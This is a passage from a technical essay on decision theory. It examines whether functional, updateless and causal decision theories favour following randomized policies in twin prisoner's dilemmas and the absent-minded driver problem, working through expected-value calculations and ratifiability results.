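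The same caution applies if the postal worker announces that the others will each cooperate with probability 0.7. The player can't tell from the announcement alone whether to treat 0.7 as fixed. She also needs to know whether the announcement would have been different if players like her had a different rule for responding to it. If so, she can't hold the number constant while she compares rules. She can hold it constant if the other players are strangers who have already posted their cards.

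*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* presents a case that is easy to confuse with separate coins. Two agents accept the same ideal decision theory, but neither has the computing power to follow it exactly, so each approximates it in her own way. Given what the ideal theory recommends, the two approximations are independent, just as the twins' coins are. But the twins run the same function, and chance enters only after it returns a distribution. The approximators' differences arise earlier, before either has a function to run, so if one of them imagines her own function returning a different answer, the other's function stays as it was. The post concludes that FDT, in its usual form, recommends defection.

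The post's preferred solution is to use conditional probabilities instead of FDT's suppositions. Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and each initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. If one agent finds that she favours cooperating, the chance that the other cooperates is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, compared with 18% if she favours defecting. At the original payoffs, that difference is worth $640,000, far more than the $1,000 she gives up by cooperating.

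A defender of FDT could reply that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. At the original payoffs, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 would be enough to make cooperation the better choice. The post argues that the chance is too small, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference would remove the dependence. Alternatively, each agent could reason as if she were settling what the ideal theory recommends. With 90% accuracy, the other agent's probability of cooperating would then be 0.1 or 0.9 depending on what she settles, which amounts to a c of 0.8. But this may not be a principled move, according to the post, since neither agent actually runs the ideal theory. Because these agents run different functions, they may well have no subjunctive dependence on each other. If so, FDT should tell them to defect, and giving them a shared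 coin wouldn't help.

In some problems, the dependence is real but makes little difference to the payoff. If the twin's cooperation were worth $1,001 to the agent and her own defection $1,000, moving from certain defection to certain cooperation would gain each twin only $1. Even slight doubt that the twin was an exact copy could outweigh that gain.

Small errors in p also matter very little near the top of a curve. In the version that pays $3,000,000 for defecting alone, twins who choose 0.74 instead of the optimal 0.75 lose about $200 out of $1,125,000. They still need to take the dependence into account, because the curve is flat there only while the $15,000 gained through the twin's act when p rises by 0.01 balances the $15,000 lost through the agent's own.

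### Is the $10,000 an effect of the agent's choice?

A causal decision theorist accepts that raising p by 0.01 costs the agent $10, but denies that she can count the $10,000 as a result of her choice, because nothing she does can change q. On this view, the agent has no reason to raise p.

This is a serious objection to FDT, but it does not depend on the coins. A causal decision theorist also defects against a deterministic twin who is certain to make the same choice. In that case, cooperating costs $1,000 through the agent's own act, and FDT credits it with $1,000,000 through the twin's act. Both amounts are 100 times the earlier ones, and the causal theorist rejects the second for the same reason. She would also defect if both twins obeyed a shared draw, since her choice of p has no causal effect on how her twin responds to the draw.

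Another of Oesterheld's examples shows that a causal decision theorist does not object to independent draws as such. An agent learns that a being called Omega will copy her overnight, and that tomorrow she and her copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. Even if she follows CDT and does not care about her copies, she should read the book and commit to cooperating, because committing tonight will cause all the copies to have the same commitment.

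Now suppose the hypnosis can only give her a probability of cooperating, up to a maximum of 0.9. By causal reasoning, committing to probability p is worth $5,000 + $33,000p, so she should choose 0.9 and expect $34,700. The causal theorist counts the full benefit of raising p, even though she knows that each copy will make her own draw the next day and none can influence another. But if the agent wakes among her copies without having committed, CDT tells her to defect. The draws are independent in both cases, but CDT's advice changes because her choice in the evening causes the other copies' distribution and her choice in the morning doesn't.

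The two sides disagree about whether an agent may count a change in her twin's distribution that she doesn't cause. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's suppositions "are not hypotheses just about your present choice", because if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, every follower of FDT in history would take both. Someone who finds such suppositions illegitimate should also reject FDT's advice about deterministic twins. Someone who accepts that advice but thinks separate coins undermine it has to explain why an agent's reasoning can settle whether her twin cooperates with certainty, but not whether her twin cooperates with probability 0.7.

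## Once the draw is known, why should the agent act on it?

Suppose the agent accepts that her reasoning settles the probability with which both twins cooperate. She picks a distribution, tosses her coin and sees that the result is "cooperate", but she could still defect. This problem arises only in dilemmas whose best policy is randomized. In the original twin dilemma, the best policy is to cooperate for certain.

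Hofstadter left his readers to look for one. He had shown that rolling a die doesn't help when the payoffs are 3, 1, 5 and 0, and he asked whether it would help if the temptation to defect were stronger. Raising the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 10 is enough to change the answer. Each twin now gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if they act differently, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. If both cooperate with probability p and draw independently, each expects

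EU(p) = 3p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 6p².

The slope, 8 − 12p, is zero at p = 2/3, where each twin expects 11/3, or about 3.67, compared with 3 if both cooperate for certain. Under the best policy, both twins cooperate with probability 4/9 and both defect with probability 1/9. Otherwise, one gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

### After the toss

The agent has drawn "cooperate", and her twin in the other room cooperates with probability 2/3. If she treats that probability as fixed, cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 and defecting is worth 10 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 7, so she would gain 5 by ignoring the draw. If she had drawn "defect", the same calculation would favor following the draw.

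Her twin can make the same calculation. If both twins defect whenever they draw "cooperate", they never cooperate, so p is 0 and each gets 1.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, argues that every theory that favours randomizing faces a problem of this kind. Someone who strictly prefers a mixture to one of the acts in it will be unhappy when that act comes up, and will want to toss the coin again. The twin who draws "cooperate" is in this position. She now expects 2, and tossing again would bring her back to 11/3 if her twin's probability of cooperating stayed at 2/3. But if both twins toss again after first drawing "cooperate", p falls to 4/9 and each expects about 3.37.

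In some of Zollman's examples, the agent regrets the coin toss whichever way it lands. In one, a traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and she judges each option by its expected value at the least favourable chance in that range. She may prefer tossing a coin to booking either of two flights, then wish she could undo the toss once she knows which flight she is on. A twin who draws "defect", by contrast, is glad, because her expectation rises from 3.67 to 7. Drawing "defect" is worth much more than a policy of defecting, which is worth 1, because the draw doesn't change the probability that her twin defects.

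Hofstadter heard a similar complaint about the Platonia dilemma, in which twenty players each send a telegram with probability 1/20 and a sole sender wins a billion dollars. A player whose roll is against sending gets nothing if she obeys it, but has a 38% chance of the billion if she sends a telegram anyway and the other nineteen stick to the policy. Hofstadter replied that someone who would ignore the die in some circumstances never really decided to follow it: "Your decision is revealed by your actions, not by your words before acting!" For players who doubt their willpower, he imagined a button that rolls a simulated die and immediately sends the telegram or not, depending on the result.

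He is right about what it means to decide. But a player with a bad roll can agree that sending a telegram would show she had never decided to follow the die, and still ask why that should stop her. The button removes her choice after the roll without giving her a reason to follow the die.

Hofstadter also let his readers try this in a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Ideally, each would have rolled a die with about 6,667 sides and entered once if a chosen side came up, so that only one or two cards arrived. He received more than 2,000, dozens of which claimed absurdly large numbers of entries, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled and stayed out. So some people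 do follow a losing draw when nobody can check, but nobody knows how many others entered after losing.

### The draw as an observation

In UDT, the draw is one more observation, which allows a fuller reply than Hofstadter's. The agent compares the policy of following the coin with the policy of ignoring it and defecting. That comparison already settles what she should do if the coin shows "cooperate", so she doesn't need a new reason to follow it when it does.

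Soto (2024) notes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent can still let a later act depend on what she learns if her prior, the probabilities she started with, favours doing so. Here, her prior favours letting the act depend on how the coin lands.

Four policies assign a definite act to each result of a coin that shows "cooperate" two times in three. The table gives the agent's expected payoff if both twins have the same policy, first before she tosses and then after she has seen her own coin but not her twin's.

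| Policy of both twins | Before the toss | After she draws "cooperate" | After she draws "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 3.67 | 2 | 7 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of the coin | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After drawing "cooperate", the agent can expect at most 4. She could expect 7 only if her twin kept following the coin while she stopped, and under FDT's assumptions she can't count on that, because the twins run the same function.

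Following the coin is better than always defecting in all three columns. So if those were the only two policies, an agent who had seen "cooperate" would still have a reason to comply. She would expect 2 if both twins followed their coins, and 1 if neither did.

But two other policies look better than following the coin once she has drawn "cooperate". Suppose she waits to see her draw and then picks whichever policy looks best for both twins. After "cooperate" she picks "do the opposite", and after "defect" she picks "follow the coin", so she defects either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so they always defect and get 1 each. To get 3.67, they have to compare the policies by the first column even after seeing their coins, as agents who follow UDT 1.1 do.

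Occasionally ignoring the draw does little harm. If each twin ignores one in ten draws of "cooperate", p falls from 2/3 to 0.6 and each still expects 3.64. If each ignores half of them, p is 1/3 and each expects 3, the same as if they always cooperated. The argument for complying is therefore about how to respond to "cooperate" in general, and it doesn't require any single lapse to do great harm.

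### How far is this like counterfactual mugging?

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, points out that paying $100 if the coin lands one way, in order to get $10,000 if it lands the other, looks like a good idea before the toss and a bad one afterwards. Likewise, following the coin looks good to a twin before the draw and bad after drawing "cooperate". One reader of the post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you have to pay when the time comes. Another objected that the coin has already landed, so paying can't improve anyone's chance of the $10,000.

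The two cases are only partly alike. In Nesov's case, the agent who hands over the money gets nothing for it in the world she is in. Here, the twin in the other room is real, and so is the twin's coin. If the agent has drawn "cooperate", her twin has too with probability 2/3. They then get 3 each by complying, but would get 1 each if their policy were to always defect. If her twin has drawn "defect", the agent gets 0 by complying, instead of the 1 she would have got under that policy. Even given what she knows after the toss, she does better on average with the policy of following the coin than with the policy of always defecting.

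The likeness is much closer if she compares following the coin with always cooperating. After drawing "cooperate", she expects only 2 if both twins follow their coins, but would expect 3 if both always cooperated. Following the coin makes up for this by giving her 7 instead of 3 when she draws "defect", but she now knows that she drew "cooperate". In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls updateless choices "mixed-upside" when their added value goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Demski adds that the claim of higher expected value then depends entirely on the agent's prior.

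This dependence is less of a problem for the twins than for the agent in Nesov's case. She first hears of the offer after the coin has landed, and has to judge it by odds she had no chance to consider beforehand. The twins chose the odds of their own coins, so they have little reason to dispute the probability of drawing "defect", though they could still be wrong about how their policies are related.

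### The case against complying

Many philosophers think a rational act must be the best one available given what the agent knows when she acts. On this view, the agent should defect after drawing "cooperate". The figure of 3.67 was the value of a gamble, and she now knows how her part of it turned out.

Schwarz's argument in *On Functional Decision Theory* supports this view. He imagines a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend refusing, since people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. But this man already faces it, and Schwarz writes that for him, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In a reply to a reader, Schwarz says that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. An agent looking at a coin that shows "cooperate" could similarly say that drawing "defect" is no longer possible. Schwarz admits that neither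 side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks why someone who isn't already updateless should start to act that way. When acting updatelessly differs from the alternative, it means doing something that is, roughly speaking, bad by one's current judgment, so Stastny wants a justification that doesn't assume the conclusion. The "before the toss" column in the table isn't enough by itself, because it shows that following the coin is best by the agent's earlier probabilities, and the critic is asking why she should still use those.

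Updating twins both end up with 1, which is a better argument. But it won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who thinks each twin did as well as she could given what the other was going to do. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* (2021), a post about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz extends this reasoning to a single person's choices over time. An agent controls only what she does now, so she should treat her future acts like those of another agent. If she can't choose a whole plan, she will misjudge her situation by evaluating it as though she could.

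Schwarz calls a plan *rationally choosable* if it would be a rational choice for someone choosing among whole plans, and *rationally implementable* if, at each step, the agent could rationally choose the act the plan specifies. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives an example, which includes a coin, of a plan that is choosable but not implementable.

An agent faces two boxes, one open and empty, the other closed. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent can take the closed box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor can foresee which option the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. Before opening the closed box, the agent has to bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes the agent would take. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and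 a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

If a follower of CDT could choose a whole plan, she couldn't settle on taking one box and betting "right", because she would then be confident that the closed box held $100 and see that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would bring her $175. The other plans without a coin fail in similar ways. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 if the box is as likely to be full as empty.

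If she makes the two choices separately, she knows in advance that she will bet "right" after a definite choice of boxes. If she also expects to take one box, taking both would bring her only $25. So she can take one box, bet "right" and collect $125. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, she should do this because it is the best of the choices that still look right once she has made them. The plan with the coin is therefore choosable but not implementable, and she does better without it.

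This is a good warning against assuming that it is always best to choose a plan and stick to it. It is a weaker argument against the twins' policy. Schwarz's agent departs from the plan by never tossing the coin, whereas the twin has already tossed hers and is deciding whether to act on the result. Schwarz also limits the principles about plans to cases where no relevant information arrives between the choices, and agrees in a comment that the result of a coin toss is new information. Finally, the conflict between plan and act comes from the way CDT evaluates plans. A follower of FDT avoids it because she treats the prediction as depending on her plan, finds that taking one box and betting "right" is worth $125, and does both.

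Critics accept that a past plan can bind an agent if she backed it with a real commitment. In Nesov's case, someone who knew about the offer beforehand could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay the $100. In the twins' case, a causal decision theorist who expects to be copied overnight would, like the agent in Oesterheld's hypnosis example, want to bind both copies in advance. She would bind them to follow a coin with a 2/3 chance of "cooperate", using something like Hofstadter's button or a contract that fines each copy more than 5 for defecting after "cooperate". Either device would raise each copy's expected payoff from 1 to 11/3, so it would be worth giving up as much as 8/3 per copy to have one. Updateless copies would get 11/3 without either device.

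A critic can accept this and still say that defecting is rational for a copy that has made no commitment. According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long recognized that being irrational is sometimes advantageous. The updateless agent does have an advantage, but critics deny that this shows which act is rational.

### When the copies share one goal

Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than change their decision theory. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a twin who cares about the other's payoff as much as her own will cooperate, even if she follows CDT. In the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 10 and 0, caring about the other twin has a different effect. The total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 10 if they act differently. The best common policy is still p = 2/3, because the total is just twice what each twin expects. If the other twin cooperates with probability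 2/3, the expected totals are

- 6 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 22/3 if the agent cooperates
- 10 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 22/3 if she defects.

She is no longer tempted to defect after drawing "cooperate", but she is indifferent between the two acts.

The same thing happens in the Platonia dilemma if the billion goes into a fund that all twenty players value equally. If a player with a bad roll sends a telegram anyway, the fund gets the money only if none of the other nineteen sends one, which has probability 0.95¹⁹. If she follows the roll, the fund gets the money if exactly one of the others sends a telegram, which has probability 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸, also equal to 0.95¹⁹. The chance is about 38% either way, so she loses nothing by following the roll, whereas she would have given up a 38% chance of the prize if the sender kept it.

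These ties arise because, when copies share one goal and follow the best common policy, none of them can do better by changing her act alone. But it isn't obvious that indifference gives an agent any reason to comply, and Zollman thinks it doesn't. A player who knows that the others are playing their parts in a mixed equilibrium has "no affirmative reason" to play hers, since any other choice among the same acts would do equally well.

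This is true of one player whose choice has no bearing on the others, but not of a policy that all the copies share. If both of the twins who care about each other treat the tie as permission to cooperate, the total falls from 22/3 to 6, and if both treat it as permission to defect, it falls to 2. So they have the same reason as before to follow the coin, which is that ignoring it is a worse policy. But they don't have to resist any temptation, so a habit of following the coin whenever two acts seem equally good would be enough. An agent who considers only her own act could easily drop the habit, though. If looking at the coin took even a little effort, she would see no point in looking, and neither would her copy.

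Zollman does find a use for randomized rules when someone is setting a norm for a whole community. The example is a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. A rule naming the people who should stay home would seem unfair and be hard to communicate, so it is easier to ask everyone to toss a coin with the same bias. Whoever sets this rule has a reason to choose it, even though nobody has a special reason to obey it once it is in place. An updateless agent is in the rule-setter's position whenever she acts, because she treats her choice of policy as settling what all her copies do.

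Small private preferences can also break the tie. Zollman describes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which slight variations in payoffs, known only to the player they affect, replace the coin. Suppose each of the twins who care about each other wakes up with a slight preference for one of the two acts, and prefers cooperation two times in three. If their preferences are independent, each twin has a small but definite reason for her act, and they behave exactly as if they had tossed coins. If they always wake up with the same preference, they always act alike, and the expected total drops to 14/3. In the selfish version of the dilemma, a slight preference for cooperation would make no difference, because defecting is worth 5 more.

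## Can an agent that weighs one act at a time arrive at the same policy?

Twins who share a goal aren't tempted to depart from their best randomized policy, because both acts are equally good. The absent-minded driver is in a similar position because his decisions at the two exits are part of one journey. In the bar, he works out that he should continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Suppose he then reaches an exit, can't remember whether he has already passed one, and considers only what to do at this exit. Will he still want to follow his plan?

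### The driver at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein found that a driver who weighs one act at a time apparently won't arrive at the same policy. They begin with a driver who can't randomize and has decided to continue at every exit. This plan takes him past both exits, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be either. Turning off now looks worth 2 (half of 0 for the first exit plus half of 4 for the second), while continuing takes him to the motel, which is worth 1. He wants to turn off, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is a driver who turns off, he can't have passed an exit already, so this must be the first one and he should continue.

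Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always meets the first exit, and meets the second two times in three. By Generalised Thirding, which weights each situation by the expected number of times he is in it, his credence (degree of belief) that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he now considers a new probability p for the rest of the trip. At the first exit, the new p would apply twice and be worth 4p − 3p². At the second, it would apply once and be worth 4 − 3p. So he expects

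(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is 1.6 at p = 2/3, but it reaches 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he wants to turn off more often than he had planned.

He loses by acting on this, because he meets the first exit on every trip and makes the same calculation there. His actual policy is therefore p = 1/3 from the start, which is worth only 1. The figure of 1.8 is right only if he has followed the old policy until now. The only probability he wouldn't want to revise in this way is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

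Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver is wrong to think he can choose for both exits at once. At one exit, he can "determine the action only there", though he knows he will reason the same way at the other. So he should assume some probability q of continuing at the other exit, find the best act at this one, and accept q only if continuing with probability q is a best act here too.

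At q = 2/3, he can compare his two acts:

- If he continues from the first exit, he has a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.
- If he turns off, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. Turning off is worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

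Piccione and Rubinstein included the same calculation in their original paper, but they didn't think it settled the matter. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), their response to critics, they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what he does later in identical circumstances. A follower of FDT would share this complaint, since she thinks a change in her reasoning at one intersection is also a change at the other. The calculation is still useful to someone who rejects its assumption, because it shows that an agent who considers changing only one act at a time can find the best policy acceptable.

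Their response also describes a version by Gilboa, who splits the driver into two agents and lets chance decide which of them meets the first exit. The probability of 2/3 is again an equilibrium if both agents must behave alike. But in another equilibrium, one agent always turns off and the other always continues, which gives an expected payoff of 2. The original driver can't use this equilibrium because he can't tell which agent he is.

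### Should he choose 0.53 instead?

The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, point out that before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it at the first exit, even though he was certain to reach it. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show that such shifts don't depend on making a decision. In their example, a car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit. The chance of passing both exits is 1/4 at the start, but 1/3 for a forgetful passenger who looks up at an exit and uses Generalised Thirding, because a trip that reaches both exits gives the passenger two occasions to look up.

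Some philosophers conclude that the driver should use a different probability once he is on the road. They argue that it is unreasonable to hold his act at the other exit fixed, since the same person will be reasoning there in the same way. He should let p vary at both exits, and let his credence about where he is vary with it. The value of p is then

(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p) + p(4 − 3p)/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

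which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At that point it is about 1.67, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3.

On this view, when the driver reaches an exit he learns that he has not already turned off into the disastrous area. He was right to favour 2/3 in the bar, and he is right to favour 0.53 now because he has new information.

A commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* derived the same number, 0.53, and rejected it because the formula counts a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once. Over 1,000 trips, a driver who continues at each exit with probability 2/3 can expect about 1,333 in total, and one who continues with probability 0.53 can expect about 1,275. The second driver does better only in average payoff per exit visited, and payoffs are awarded per trip.

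Defenders of 0.53 also have a betting argument. Suppose a bookmaker offers the driver a bet in the bar on whether he will avoid the disastrous area, and a further bet at each exit. A driver who avoids the area passes the first exit and meets the second, so he makes the roadside bet twice. To avoid combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens, his odds at an exit must be double his odds in the bar. With p = 2/3, the odds in the bar are 2 to 1, so at an exit they should be 4 to 1, a credence of 4/5. Generalised Thirding already gives this credence, since (3/5)(2/3) + (2/5)(1) = 4/5. So the betting argument supports the credences that make 2/3 acceptable, but it doesn't show that the driver should vary both acts when he uses them.

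If he does want to vary both acts, he can weigh the exits in another way. Tewolde and colleagues describe two standard combinations, causal decision theory with Generalised Thirding and evidential decision theory with "generalized double halving". In the second, he divides each possible trip's ordinary probability equally among the exits it includes. Each trip then counts once in the total, so he gets 4p − 3p², the same formula as in the bar.

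| How he weighs the exits | What he varies | Probability of continuing | Value judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every visit | This act only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counts every visit, with credences fixed in advance | Both acts | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Counts every visit, with credences that change with p | Both acts | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Divides each trip among its exits | This act only | 0.74 | 1.32 |
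| Divides each trip among its exits, with credences that change with p | Both acts | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein criticize the halving rule with a bet. A fair coin determines whether an agent will face one decision or two, which she can't tell apart. At each, she may accept a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one decision and loses $1 if there are two. A halver thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she accepts. She then wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of $0.45. The criticism works if she considers one bet at a time. But if she realizes that accepting once means accepting every time, she counts the loss as $2 and declines. So neither way of assigning credences is a mistake by itself. The driver goes wrong only when he combines one of them with the wrong assumption about whether his choice settles one decision or all of them.

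### Why the best policy passes the test

The tie at 2/3 follows from a general theorem. Suppose that all the dependants are exact copies, and let E[u | π] be the ex ante expected utility of a policy π. Consider a small change in which the agent takes action a with probability ε and otherwise follows π. The slope toward a is the rate at which this changes her expected utility:

D_a(π) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of (E[u | (1 − ε)π + εa] − E[u | π]) / ε.

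A ratifiable policy is one from which she sees no gain in departing in a single act, given that she expects to follow it everywhere else. For a causal reasoner with Generalised Thirding, the theorem says that

π is ratifiable if and only if D_a(π) ≤ 0 for every action a.

The agent is content with each act exactly when no small shift of probability toward any action would raise the policy's value. The best policy always meets this condition, since otherwise some small shift would improve it.

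Suppose the driver raises p from 0.50 to 0.51. Making the change only at the first exit would gain him 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025. Making it only at the second, which he reaches half the time, would lose him 0.5 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.015. Together these give a gain of 0.0100. The true gain is 0.0097, and the difference of 0.0003 comes from the 1 chance in 10,000 that the change affects his act at both exits. Making the shift ten times smaller makes the separate effects ten times smaller but the joint effect a hundred times smaller. For a very small shift, only the separate effects matter, so the slope of his expected payoff is a sum over single acts.

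Generalised Thirding adds up the same effects with the same weights. If s is a place where the agent decides, the slope weights a change of act at s by the expected number of visits to s. Her credence in being at s is that number divided by N, the expected number of decisions in total. Therefore

D_a(π) = N × (value of taking a here − value of following π here),

where both values use her credences and assume that she follows π everywhere else. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the driver's gain from continuing, as opposed to turning off, as (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) when he continues with probability q at the other exit. The slope of his expected utility in the bar is 4 − 6q, and 1 + q is the number of exits he expects to meet. Both expressions are zero at q = 2/3.

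With a shared draw, the two calculations no longer match. If the driver has to obey a single coin toss at both exits, his best policy is to always continue. But at an exit under that policy, he expects 2 from turning off and only 1 from continuing, as in the version where he couldn't randomize. The slope now measures the effect of changing what he does at both exits together, and no such change gets him home. Cooper and colleagues show that their results also fail without independent draws.

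Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best policy is ratifiable in problems with any number of information sets. They wrote expected utility as a polynomial in the action probabilities and compared its derivatives, much as above. Aumann, Hart and Perry had a similar result for the driver, and Dai notes that their condition leads to the same equation as planning in the bar. Cooper and colleagues credit the exact "if and only if" version to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which builds on Piccione and Rubinstein's proof. Policies other than the best one can also be ratifiable, so some writers on UDT overstate the result when they shorten it to "UDT = CDT + SIA", where SIA is another name for Generalised Thirding.

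### Bad policies that also pass

Suppose the payoffs on the highway are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel. The driver should continue both times and collect 2. But if he expects to turn off at every exit, he is certain that he is at the first one, since he would never have got past it. Turning off here gets him 1, whereas if he continues, he will turn off at the next exit and get 0. So he turns off, and his policy is ratifiable even though it earns 1 instead of 2.

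His expected utility is 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of −1 + 4p. The slope is −1 at p = 0, so small increases in p make him worse off. If he continues a tenth of the time, he expects 0.92, and he does better than always turning off only when p is above one half. The two other ratifiable policies are continuing for certain and continuing with probability 1/4. At p = 1/4, continuing and turning off are both worth 0.8 to him at an exit. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth 0.875, the lowest value of any policy he could choose.

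An agent who chooses whole policies doesn't get stuck. She compares turning off at both exits, worth 1, with continuing at both, worth 2, and picks the second. She can make this comparison because she can suppose that both acts change together by a large amount. An agent who varies one act can't gain this ability by improving her credences, because they are already correct at p = 0, where she is certain that she is at the first exit.

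She could try to avoid this problem by listing all the ratifiable policies and choosing the one with the highest ex ante expected utility. This gives the right answer whenever a best policy exists, because the best policy is ratifiable. But in the last step she compares whole policies, so she is no longer deciding one act at a time.

### Does the same reasoning work for selfish twins?

The driver cares about the same payoff at both exits, whereas each twin in the original twin prisoner's dilemma cares about her own payoff. The theorem applies to the dilemma only if the agent is unsure which twin she is and cares about one particular twin's payoff either way.

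With those assumptions, her credence of being either twin is one half. If she is the twin whose payoff counts, cooperating costs $1,000. If she is the other, cooperating adds $1,000,000 to the payoff that counts. On average, cooperating gains her

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

This is half of the $999,000 slope found earlier, as it should be with two decisions, and she cooperates.

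The doubt also removes the temptation to defect in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 10 and 0. There, an agent who had drawn "cooperate" stood to gain 5 by defecting if she thought only of her own act. If she is instead the twin whose payoff doesn't count, cooperating raises the other twin's payoff by 3 if that twin cooperates, which has probability 2/3, and by 9 if that twin defects, for an average gain of 5. The two amounts cancel, so she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

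But a selfish twin would probably object that her payoff is the one that goes to the person in this room, whichever twin that is. She then has no doubt about the effect of her act, so under causal decision theory she should defect. The argument works better for an agent who might be a simulation, since a simulation could reasonably care about what happens to the real person. It works for selfish twins only if they are unsure of the effect of their acts and also care about a twin who may be someone else, which may not be true of them. An updateless agent needs neither the doubt nor the concern, because she chooses the policy before asking which twin she is.

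### Copies that match only loosely

Cooper and colleagues use the idea of simulation to extend the theorem beyond exact copies. They ask whether a dependant's behaviour could have come from sampling the agent's act several times and applying some rule to the samples. If so, the agent can imagine that she is one of the samples. All the dependants in the enlarged problem are exact copies, so the original theorem applies.

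In the bank robbery example, Theodora has to cooperate on two separate occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability F(p), as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six.

Two decisions with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, alongside one real one. By Generalised Thirding, Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. She then works out what cooperating would do:

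- If she is real, cooperating costs her 2.
- If she is a simulation, her act makes a difference only when the other two simulations in her group disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, her vote moves Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. This raises the real Dorothea's payoff by 3 if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p). The expected gain is 2p(1 − p) × (2/3) × 3 × F(p), or 4p(1 − p)F(p).

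The two acts are equally good when (6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) = (1/7) × 2. Between 0 and 1, this happens at p ≈ 0.36, the worst policy found earlier (worth about 1.68), and at p ≈ 0.88, the best (worth about 2.19).

Always defecting is also ratifiable, and is worth about 2.08. If all the simulations defect, a single vote for cooperation never changes the majority, so Dorothea expects only to lose by cooperating. If they all cooperate, a single defection doesn't change the majority either, so she would depart from a policy of always cooperating.

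So the theorem leaves Dorothea with three candidates, and which one she reaches may depend on where she starts. Suppose she keeps adjusting p a little toward whichever act looks better. If she starts at 0.40, she moves up to 0.88, but if she starts at 0.30, she moves down to 0 and stays there.

The credence of 6/7 shouldn't be taken too literally. Theodora could run and ignore a fourth simulation on each occasion without changing her behaviour. Dorothea's credence of being a simulation would rise to 8/9, but if she were one, her act would have a one in four chance of going unused, and the two changes cancel. Cooper and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies never depend on such details. This is reassuring about the method, but it also suggests that the credences are a device for calculating slopes, since Dorothea has no independent way to tell whether 6/7 or 8/9 is right.

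A dependence function can come from a fixed number of samples only if it is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients when each action's probability is a separate variable. The dependence function in the second version of the story contains a square root, so it doesn't qualify. For such cases, Cooper and colleagues use either a series of simulation models that increasingly approximate the true function or a single model that matches its slope at the policy Dorothea expects to follow. They also define "Generalised Generalised Thirding", which assigns credences directly from those slopes without referring to simulations. The best policy is always ratifiable under this rule if the dependence functions are differentiable. In some problems where a function has jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner.

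### Agents that learn which acts pay

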